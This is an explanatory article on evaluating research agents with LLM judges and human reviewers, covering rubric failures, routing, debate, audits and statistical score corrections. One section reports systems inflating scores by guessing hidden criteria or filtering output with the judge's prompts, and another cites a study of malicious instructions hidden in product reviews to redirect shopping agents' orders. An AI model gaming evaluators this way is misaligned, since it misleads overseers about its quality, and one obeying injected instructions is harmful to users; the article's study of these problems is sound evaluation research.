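Dev and colleagues recommend the single call as the default, partly because it is cheap. Three people without training in biology graded the 48 answers with an average error of 0.187, compared with 0.120 for GPT-4.1, although the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for individual graders. They estimate that the LLM costs less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. However, the single call returns only one grade, so teams that want to improve an agent can't tell which requirement the judge found missing unless they also request a verdict on each one in the prompt.

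### How written criteria fail

#### Omitted criteria

A matcher can't detect that the list is incomplete. Suppose 25 facts matter for the semiconductor report and the expert lists 20 of them. One agent covers all 20 but none of the other five, and a second covers 16 of the 20 and all of the other five. The first scores 100% and the second 80%, although the second covers 21 of the facts that matter and the first only 20.

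Coverage also doesn't measure what else is in the report. An agent that includes every nugget and ten invented claims still gets full marks, so TREC separately evaluates whether the cited sources support the claims.

A second expert would fill some gaps by writing an independent list, which would take about 2.5 hours per question if TREC's figures apply. In *RubricBench*, a senior reviewer kept only criteria that both annotators agreed on. This removes personal preferences, but also every important point that only one annotator thought of. To find omissions, it is better to start with everything on either list and discuss the differences. Someone should also occasionally read a few outputs without the list, which takes as much work as ordinary blind grading.

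#### Wording that is too narrow or too broad

If a nugget gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet, a report that says 93 metres may not match it. Li and colleagues avoid this by storing a question with several acceptable answers and recording whether an output needs one of them or all of them. Someone has to collect those answers, and each extra one adds a chance of accepting something wrong. A nugget can also be too broad, such as "discusses supply problems", which would match every report on the shortage.

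An answer's score also depends on how finely the expert divides the facts. For the question on the triangular trade, one edited list had separate nuggets for selling war captives, criminals and debtors. An answer that said only that rulers captured and sold slaves missed all three, but it would have received full credit under a list with one general nugget.

Dietz's preview reveals such problems early. Each rewording requires another round of matching and takes more of the expert's time. The expert may also fit the wording too closely to the outputs on the screen, so the team should try the final version on outputs the expert hasn't seen.

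#### Valid solutions that nobody foresaw

Dietz and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on search evaluation that generative systems can produce too many equally valid responses for anyone to assess them all by hand. Fixed test collections already have this problem with newer search systems, which find documents that no assessor judged. An agent that explained the chip shortage well, but in a way the expert hadn't considered, would likewise get no credit for it.

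Criteria that describe a result rather than a method leave more room for such solutions, but they are harder for a matcher to check. A team can also have people read outputs that score badly on the list but well with a general LLM judge. If an output contains something valuable and new, the expert adds a nugget and the matcher checks all the outputs again. Rechecking 100 attempts would cost $6,600 at PaperBench's price. The new scores can't be compared with those already published, and nuggets taken from a new agent's output may favour that agent.

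#### Criteria that systems can guess

An agent can also do well by predicting the list of nuggets. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Crucible, a system that writes its own nuggets from the documents it finds and then builds a report to cover them. On 19 TREC report requests for which assessors had written nuggets without help from an LLM, Crucible still predicted some of the assessors' nuggets. For the request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, both lists included the question of how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson.

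To see how far this could go, the researchers gave Crucible the assessors' exact nuggets. Its measured coverage rose by 44% to 59%. When it also used the LLM judge's own prompts to filter its sentences, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on coverage and the other three measures. This is a simulated extreme case, and no real system is known to have guessed a whole list of nuggets. The researchers compared one such report with an ordinary Crucible report and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts.

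Knowing the judge's prompts inflated scores in a real evaluation too. At TREC 2025, researchers filtered sentences with the judge's citation prompt, which raised the measured share of supported citations from 0.83 to 0.99. In a related task where people checked the citations, the researchers' methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80 on a similar measure. The tasks differed, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

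Predicting what a reader needs is part of writing a good report, so an agent that guesses a nugget and covers it well deserves the credit. The score becomes misleading when the agent covers the listed points and neglects everything else. This is more likely when a machine drafts the nuggets, because an agent built on a similar model may come up with the same ones. A machine draft saves an hour and a half per question, but it may make the test less independent of the agents being tested.

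The main remedy is to keep the criteria secret. PaperBench hides its rubrics from the agents during the task, and Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms that run an evaluation without revealing the nuggets or the prompts to developers. But developers then can't see which nuggets their agent missed, and outsiders can't check whether the criteria were any good. A team can publish old criteria for others to inspect once it has replaced them, but experts then have to keep writing new ones.

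## Sending selected cases to people, and helping them decide

Some outputs need a person's decision even when the criteria are good. A team with 5,000 reports on the semiconductor shortage and time to read only 500 has to choose which 500 to read. In routing, an LLM judge grades every report, and a rule selects which ones go to people for a decision. This works only if the rule selects reports the judge graded wrongly and people grade those reports more accurately than the judge did.

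### Rules for choosing the cases

The simplest rule is to send a case to a person when the judge's confidence falls below a threshold. A team can ask the judge to state its confidence, or run it many times and measure how often it gives the same verdict. Either figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Disagreement among several judges is another signal, and it worked well in the study of risky agent actions by Shang and colleagues.

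*Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) combines confidence with a measure of disagreement to select cases for people. Four models rated, from 1 to 5, questions a search engine could ask to clarify an ambiguous query. The method accepted the models' majority rating if their stated confidence averaged at least 90%, with a standard deviation of at most 14 points, and sent the rest to people. This reduced human work by 45%, and the paper describes the quality as comparable to full human annotation.

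That conclusion is too generous. The researchers simulated the review by giving each routed case its existing human rating. They also measured quality against those ratings, so every routed case automatically counted as correct. By the published counts, the final ratings differed from people's on 239 of 1,034 items. All 239 must have been among the roughly 465 items that the models decided alone, so the models were wrong on about half of these. Three quarters of the differences were only one point, but a team that needs exact ratings could not rely on the models' ratings.

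The rule also measured disagreement poorly, because it compared the models' confidence and not their ratings. If two models were 95% confident in a rating of 2 and the other two were 95% confident in a rating of 5, the standard deviation of their confidence would be zero.

A team can also fix in advance which kinds of case go to a person. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, test whether agents know when to act and when to refuse over long tasks, for example when an employee gradually works towards having a confidential report sent outside the company. Programs check what the agent did and whether it had approval, and LLM judges assess what the programs can't. A person reviews the run if any of these conditions holds:

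- The judges reach materially different outcomes.
- A judge's confidence is below the threshold.
- The programs establish what happened but not whether the agent's refusal or action was justified.
- Something went wrong during the run and its effect on the outcome is unclear.
- The evidence supports more than one plausible interpretation.

The last condition applies only if someone or something notices the second interpretation. If that is left to the judge, the condition is effectively a confidence rule. Triggers based on the agent's actions don't depend on the judge's confidence. For example, a team could review every run in which the agent spent money or sent a file to an outsider.

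### When routing raises accuracy

People don't have to be better than the judge overall for routing to help. They have to be better on the cases they receive:

accuracy with routing = judge's accuracy on all cases + share routed × (people's accuracy on routed cases − judge's accuracy on routed cases)

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI fact-checker split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left 33 on average. They took the majority verdict of the remaining runs as the AI's verdict, and the share of runs that agreed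 with it as the AI's confidence. They used the majority label of three raters with special training in fact-checking as the correct answer.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowdworkers without that training were right 75.1% of the time individually. Their majority verdicts, based on five or six ratings per sentence, were right on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI.)

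On 280 sentences the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, which with 33 runs means a split no clearer than 20 to 13. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, and the crowdworkers' majority on 71.3%. The AI's accuracy was thus 27 points lower than on the whole set, while the crowdworkers' was only 9 to 13 points lower, depending on which overall figure is correct. Sending these sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI gave

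87.7% + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 87.7% + 1.6% = 89.3%

The AI was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences and the crowdworkers on about 200. Routing therefore gained about 30 correct verdicts and required about 1,500 human ratings. This is a net gain, because the crowdworkers also got many sentences wrong that the AI had got right. In a later group, single raters were right on 61.5% of the hard sentences that the AI had got wrong and on 71.3% of those it had got right. At those rates, one rater judging all 280 would correct 68 of the AI's errors and introduce 49 new ones.

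Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. They later collected new human ratings, and routing again beat the AI alone, but the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same. The fact-checker was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. A stronger model would leave fewer sentences that untrained people judge better than it does, and a team using one would have to check whether any remain.

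### What to show the person who decides

An AI fact-checker may find useful web pages even when it has low confidence in its verdict. Jain and colleagues therefore tested whether its output could help people with the sentences that were hard for it to check. They divided crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. One of the nine saw only the search results, and another saw the search results and evidence, meaning word-for-word quotations the AI had selected from web pages. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a debate between two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

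Showing people the evidence with the search results was the only help that significantly improved their accuracy on the 280 hard sentences. The table compares it with no help and with a fuller display.

| What raters saw | All hard sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (implied) |

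Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were the most accurate when the AI was right, but much less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with a confidence score. When they saw only the verdict, the drop in accuracy on the AI's mistakes was not quite statistically significant, so showing the verdict alone may do less harm than adding reasoning or a confidence score.

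Showing reviewers the AI's evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. If the AI found the right page but misread it, a reviewer who sees the quotation can still reach the correct verdict. A reviewer who sees the AI's conclusion has less reason to check the evidence.

The result for evidence is weaker than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because that value wasn't corrected for the nine comparisons with the unaided group. If no form of help worked and the tests were independent, at least one of the nine comparisons would have a p-value that low about 19% of the time. Evidence also didn't differ significantly from most of the other forms of help.

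#### How practice changed the result

To get enough ratings for majority votes, the researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 people, including many who had taken part before. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences. With these votes, routing reached 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, two percentage points more than with the unaided raters in the first experiment.

The study attributes the two points to the evidence, but these raters had also had more practice. A third round separated the two explanations better because it included a new group without help. By then, unaided raters were individually right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. This 6.8-point rise was larger than the 6.0 points that evidence had added earlier, though some of it may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

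| Majority verdicts of experienced raters | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference overall, and on the hard sentences individual raters did significantly worse with the fullest display (70.0%) than without help (74.1%). Most of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice. Perhaps experienced raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's quotations added little, while its verdicts could still mislead them.

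Paying for accuracy had a limited effect. Some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Unaided raters offered the bonus did better than those without it on sentences that the AI had got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Every form of help also made people slower, so evidence should be judged by how much it improves their verdicts.

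For a research agent's report, showing the evidence means putting each cited passage beside the claim it is supposed to support. The judge's verdict can stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded a grade. BLINDSPOT's reviewers instead receive a packet with the relevant policy, the agent's actions, and each judge's label and confidence. The policy and actions are evidence, but these reviewers don't need the labels and confidence scores to decide the case, and such information led to over-reliance in the DeepMind study.

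#### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the person can judge a question they couldn't answer alone.

In the DeepMind study, raters who saw a debate were right on 64.9% of the hard sentences, not significantly below the 67.3% of unaided raters. They didn't over-rely on the AI when its main verdict was wrong, but they also gained nothing when it was right, so they may have ignored it. The debate's two outputs together were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

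This was a weak test of debate, since each side made its case once and neither could answer the other. Jain and colleagues report that earlier experiments found a benefit mainly when the debaters could see information that the person judging couldn't, such as the text a question was about. Without that advantage, debate helped little, and extra rounds didn't help further. A reviewer of a research report can usually open the sources, so a direct link to the relevant passage may help more than a debate.

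### Why help often fails to beat the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses occurred in tasks that involved making a decision, as grading does. Combinations did better when people alone outperformed the AI. MIT Sloan, the authors' business school, adds that combinations also worked well for creating content.

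Requiring a team of people and an AI to beat the better of the two is a demanding standard. If people are right 75% of the time, an AI 88%, and the two together 85%, the AI has raised people's accuracy by 10 points, but the AI alone would still be more accurate. Human graders are often in this position now that LLM judges outperform untrained people on many tasks.

Routing can change that by sending people the cases they still judge better than the AI does. In the DeepMind study, people who rated every sentence did not beat the AI, even with its help. The combination did better only because the AI kept the sentences on which it was confident. The average in the meta-analysis therefore suggests that a team should look for the cases where people have an advantage before it designs help for them, but it doesn't show that adding people is pointless.

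Missing feedback may explain some of the poor results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with good results when people also received this feedback, and with bad results when they didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than feedback may have caused the differences. Graders of open-ended work rarely find out whether they were right, but a team could tell them by including some reports with known faults and showing the answers afterwards.

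#### Critiques

A critique lists an output's faults and leaves the verdict to the person. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that pointed out bugs in code. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. They also cite a trade-off that the OpenAI team described, in which a critic that reports more problems also invents more. People could still help by removing invented problems, even if they don't find more real ones.

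A critique can work like evidence, by pointing to something a person can check, such as a line of code or a missing passage, or like a verdict, by arguing that the whole output is bad. The over-reliance in the DeepMind study suggests that graders would handle the first kind better, although the study did not test critiques in this form.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in such schemes. They reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show a benefit from a simple protocol, and highlighted a strategy in which people answer a question themselves when they know the answer. Someone who does this and trusts the AI on everything else can score well without examining any critique. An experiment on critiques should therefore compare them with this strategy as well as with unaided grading.

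### Advice or a second independent judgement

A team can also have a person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's verdicts. If they agree, that verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This method is called a hybrid confirmation tree.

Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *m* the accuracy of the machine. If all their errors are independent, then

accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*

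The first term covers cases in which the first person and the machine are both right. The second covers cases in which only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with that person, and the third covers those in which only the machine is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. If *h* and *m* are both 80%, the result is 64% + 12.8% + 12.8% = 89.6%. A majority of three such people would be just as accurate, but would need three human judgements per case, or 2.32 if the third person joined only after a disagreement, compared with 1.32 for the tree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) derived this advantage in more general form in *The hybrid confirmation tree*.

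*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, recognising deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points on the pooled data.

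The difference came from the third of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed:

| When person and AI disagreed | Cases per 100 | Final answer right with advice | Final answer right with tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 21 | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 13 | 80% | 47% |

For every 100 cases, advice led to about 17.5 right answers in these disagreements, and the tiebreaker led to about 21. People who received advice usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right, whereas a tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend. Their reluctance to switch is the opposite of the over-reliance in the DeepMind study, perhaps because people in some of these datasets had committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

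The tree's weakness, also shown in the table, is that when the AI was wrong, tiebreakers sided with it more than half the time, even though they didn't know what it had said. Cases that mislead a machine often mislead people too, which is the problem of correlated errors. Compared with advice, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate over all cases in which the AI was wrong, and 10.4 points more accurate over all cases in which it was right. If those differences held elsewhere, the tree would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. On the DeepMind study's low-confidence sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, so the tree's expected advantage there would be less than 2 points.

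Berger and colleagues compared designs that required different amounts of human work. The tree required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while advice used one person throughout. A fairer comparison would give the advised group a second opinion in the same number of cases. Berger and colleagues also simulated the tiebreakers by pairing people who had each judged the same case alone. A real tiebreaker who knows that two graders have disagreed may examine the case more carefully, or may guess which answer came from the machine.

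Even when people received explanations with the AI's advice, the tree was more accurate than they were in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task in which people had to recognise fake hotel reviews. On that task, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so human tiebreakers did little better than chance. With those figures, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 69%, far below that of the AI alone.

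A team should therefore also ask when the tree beats the machine. Under the same assumption of independent errors, it does if

*h*²(1 − *m*) > (1 − *h*)²*m*

The left side is the share of cases in which both people would be right and the machine wrong, and the right side is the share in which both people would be wrong and the machine right. Two people who are each right 75% of the time can improve on a machine that is up to 90% accurate. If they are each right 70% of the time, they can improve on one that is up to about 84% accurate.

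By this formula, the tree would have reached about 89% in the DeepMind study, nearly the same as routing by confidence. The true result would have been lower, because people and the AI found some of the same sentences hard. The tree would also have needed about 2,500 ratings instead of 1,500, but a person would have looked at every sentence, including those on which the AI was confidently wrong.

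If good graders are scarce, they are most useful as tiebreakers. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues could sort people by how well they did alone. When a top performer broke the ties, weak performers gained 17 points over their results with AI advice, and other top performers gained 5.6. Everyone did slightly worse than with AI advice when a weak performer broke the ties. A team could have junior graders and the judge grade each report separately, and send only their disagreements to a senior expert.

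Larger groups may do better still. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different mistakes. Adding one model to a group of people improved the group's diagnoses, and so did adding one person to a group of models.

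### Errors that the judge is sure of

If people review only the cases where the judge is unsure, they won't see the errors it makes confidently. In the DeepMind study, the AI made about 236 errors. Around 111 were in the 280 sentences sent to people, and the other 125 were in the 1,638 that nobody reviewed. Even if people had been right about all 280, overall accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5%.

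Raising the threshold catches more of these errors but also sends people more sentences that the AI had judged correctly. With the first group of raters, routing stopped outperforming the AI alone at a threshold of about 74%. People would then have received nearly a third of the sentences, and their new mistakes would have cancelled out their corrections.

The problem is worse if the judge rarely flags a case as uncertain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested shopping agents by hiding malicious instructions in places such as product reviews. One instruction was to have the order delivered to the attacker's address. GPT-5 judged whether each attack had succeeded, whether the agent had behaved erratically and, for attacks hidden in web pages, whether it had failed at the user's own task. The researchers told GPT-5 to flag a label for human review if the evidence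 was ambiguous.

The judge flagged fewer than 1% of its labels, which the paper takes to mean that it reached an unambiguous decision in nearly every case. But people labelled a random half of the 3,168 runs using the same evidence and criteria, and their labels differed from the judge's on 9.3% of runs for the success of the attack, 10.3% for the user's task and 12.1% for erratic behaviour. Even if every flag had marked one of these disagreements, the flags would have covered only about a tenth of them.

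The study used the flags only for diagnosis, not to send cases to people, and the people may have been wrong in some of the disagreements. But a team that relied on the judge's flags to choose cases for human review would have missed at least nine tenths of the labels that people disputed. The random sample revealed these disputed labels because it didn't depend on the judge's confidence.

#### Random audits

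In a random audit, people grade a random sample of the cases that the rule left to the machine, without seeing its verdicts. If the DeepMind researchers had audited 100 of their AI's confident verdicts, they would have expected about 8 errors. Finding 8 would have given a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15% for the error rate. Small audits can miss rare errors. A sample of 100 with no errors is still compatible with an error rate as high as about 3%. At that rate, 4,500 unread reports would include 135 wrong verdicts.

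An audit tests the routing rule, though it corrects only the few errors in its sample. In the DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on 39.5% of the routed sentences and 7.6% of the others, so its confidence separated hard cases from easy ones reasonably well. If an audit found similar error rates in the two groups, the rule would be little better than choosing cases at random, and the team should look for a better signal.

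Audits also show what kinds of error the rule misses. Suppose the auditors of the semiconductor reports find that the judge confidently passes reports that cite press releases as independent sources. The team can then add a trigger that sends every report with such a citation to a person, and recheck the old reports. The team should record which cases came from the audit and which from the rule, because only the audited cases were chosen at random.

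*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used both methods for a language-learning dataset at Duolingo. The task was to decide what a sentence reveals about its speaker, for example that someone who mentions grandchildren is elderly. People labelled the sentences before any model did. For a second round of labelling, the researchers chose about two sentences on which the model and the people disagreed for every one on which they agreed. A senior expert then reviewed some of the remaining disagreements and audited labels at random. If the researchers had checked only disagreements, they would have missed any errors that the people and the model shared.

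An audit takes reading time away from the routed cases, but the loss is small. Suppose the team with time for 500 reports reads 100 for an audit and 400 that were routed. If people are right 11 percentage points more often than the judge on routed cases, as in the DeepMind study, the team ends up with about 11 fewer correct verdicts out of 5,000.

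## Estimating an agent's score from many machine verdicts and few human labels

A random audit shows how often a judge errs. The audit's human labels can also correct the agent's overall score, but many teams use them only to validate the judge. For *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, two annotators graded 100 trajectories. The paper cites their 95.7% agreement with the LLM judge on individual criteria (kappa 0.89) as evidence that the judge is reliable. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to the wider practice of validating a judge this way and then leaving the human ratings out of the main analysis.

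High agreement doesn't guarantee that the judge's average is right. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 runs of a research agent. With so many runs, the 95% confidence interval is only about one percentage point either side, so the figure looks very precise. The team then picks 200 of the runs at random, and people grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
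|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 115 | 9 | 124 |
| Person fails | 25 | 51 | 76 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge and the people agree on 83% of these runs (kappa 0.62). But the judge passed 25 runs that people failed and failed only 9 that people passed, so its errors don't cancel out. People passed 62% of the sample, which is far outside the narrow interval calculated from the judge's verdicts.

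In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons of equally good systems using a biased judge's raw scores. A sound test would find a false difference 5% of the time. With pass-or-fail verdicts and a kappa of 0.81, the comparisons found one about 37% of the time. With rating scales, the risk was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a judge that agrees closely with people adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

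### Correcting for the judge's error rates

A judge's sensitivity and specificity determine how the true pass rate turns into the measured one. Collecting the terms of that formula gives

measured pass rate = true pass rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (measured pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

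Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, the judge passed 115 of the 124 good runs (a sensitivity of 92.7%) and failed 51 of the 76 bad ones (a specificity of 67.1%). The corrected pass rate is therefore

(0.700 + 0.671 − 1) / (0.927 + 0.671 − 1) = 0.371 / 0.598 ≈ 62%

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the bias depends on the agent. This judge would overrate any agent whose true pass rate is below about 82% and underrate any agent above that, because a better agent produces fewer bad runs that the judge could wrongly pass and more good runs that it could wrongly reject.

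The weakness of the correction is its denominator, known as Youden's J. Dividing by 0.598 makes any sampling error in the numerator 1.7 times as large, and with a J of 0.1 it would be ten times as large. If θ is the true pass rate and *p* the judge's pass rate on *N* runs, then

standard error² = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/good runs labelled + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/bad runs labelled] / J²

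The standard error here is 4.3 percentage points. The team would have done better to ignore the judge and report the pass rate from the human labels on the 200 runs, which has a standard error of 3.4 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a better estimate than the human labels alone. Even in the most favourable case, with unlimited machine verdicts and an agent that passes half its tasks, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chat answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

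### Correcting by the average gap

A different correction doesn't need the error rates. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the gap between the human label and the judge's verdict is −1 for the 25 wrongly passed runs, +1 for the 9 wrongly failed ones, and 0 for the rest. The average gap is −16/200 = −0.08, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The team adds this to the judge's average:

estimate = judge's average on all runs + average (human label − judge's verdict) on the sample = 0.70 − 0.08 = 62%

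Over many random samples, the average gap equals the human average on all runs minus the judge's average on all runs. Adding it to the judge's average therefore leaves the human average, however bad the judge is. Statisticians call this a difference estimator, and it has been the basis of a family of methods called prediction-powered inference since 2023.

Its standard error has one part for the machine verdicts and one for the gap:

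√(0.70 × 0.30/10,000 + 0.4²/200) = √(0.000021 + 0.000800) ≈ 2.9 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 68%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so having the judge grade another 10,000 runs would hardly narrow the interval. Without the judge, the team would need 0.62 × 0.38/0.000821 ≈ 287 human labels for the same precision, so the judge's verdicts save the team about 87 labels.

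The gain comes from correcting for chance differences between the sampled runs and the full set. Suppose the 200 sampled runs had happened to be easier than average, so that the judge passed 74% of them and people passed 66%. The estimate from the human labels alone would have been 66%. The average gap between human and judge verdicts would still have been −0.08, so the corrected estimate would have stayed at 62%.

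This judge is too noisy to deserve full weight, however. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all runs − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.66, because people passed 82% of the runs that the judge passed (115/140) and 15% of the runs it failed (9/60), a difference of 67 percentage points.

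| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 70% | 0.5 points | none, because it is biased |
| Human labels alone | 62% | 3.4 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 62% | 4.3 points | 130 |
| Difference estimator | 62% | 2.9 points | 287 |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.66 | 62% | 2.7 points | 330 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that the difference estimator always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also showed that for pass-or-fail labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method that makes no further assumptions. Both results require that the runs people label are chosen purely at random.

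### Using old labels for a new agent

Rogan–Gladen has the advantage that its error rates may carry over to a new agent. Suppose the next version of the agent truly passes 80% of its runs, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge will pass 0.927 × 0.80 + 0.329 × 0.20, or about 81%, of the new runs. Applying the old gap of −0.08 would give 73%, seven points too low, but Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives 80%. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen when the labelled and test runs have different pass rates.

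But the judge's error rates often don't carry over to other agents. Newer agents may make subtler mistakes, which the judge misses more often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when two models share one set of labels. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged their answers. The benchmark has an answer key, so the two models' true accuracies were known.

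| Difference, Gemma minus Qwen | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True | +4.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its confidence interval still excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from wrong ones. Using separate labels for each model restored the correct sign, but the estimate was three times the true difference. With a judge this poor, it makes sense to claim less or rely on human labels.

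The mathematics result shows that sharing human labels between two models can mislead when their scores are close. The shared correction produced a confident winner between two practically tied models, even though the judge's J did not differ significantly between them. A team comparing two agents should therefore label a random sample from each. Labelling the same tasks for both helps further, because a hard task then affects both scores.

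### How many labels a judge can save

The value of the judge's verdicts depends on ρ, the correlation between them and the human labels. With unlimited machine verdicts, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. In the example ρ² is 0.40, so the limit is about 1.7. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better with pass-or-fail verdicts and randomly chosen labels, unless it uses further information about the tasks.

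Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no better than the model it grades, meaning it agrees with the true label at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. Two hundred human labels combined with the judge's verdicts then give an estimate at most as precise as 400 human labels alone would, however many runs the judge grades.

Suppose, for example, that an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and the judge is right about 90 of the runs. If the judge catches all 10 failures, its 10 errors must be good runs it rejected, so only half its rejections are right. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead passes every run, it is still right 90% of the time, but its verdicts give no information about which runs failed.

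A weak judge can put strong models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 10 more. Model A matches the judge on 95 questions and model B on 90, so the better model gets the lower score.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for existing benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the strongest judges of the time could reduce the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when they graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, GPT-4 stayed below a factor of two for every model. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a plain verdict increased the reduction somewhat. The models are old, but the mathematical limit also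 applies to new ones.

The limit is looser when the judge is more accurate than the agent. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, each human label can be worth up to four. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 17% of runs and the agent fails 38%, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply. It would apply if a new version of the agent succeeded on 90% of runs while the judge was still right on only 83%. The limit will never apply to some tasks, because checking them is much easier than doing them. For example, a judge may reliably recognise that a booking went through even if it couldn't have made the booking.

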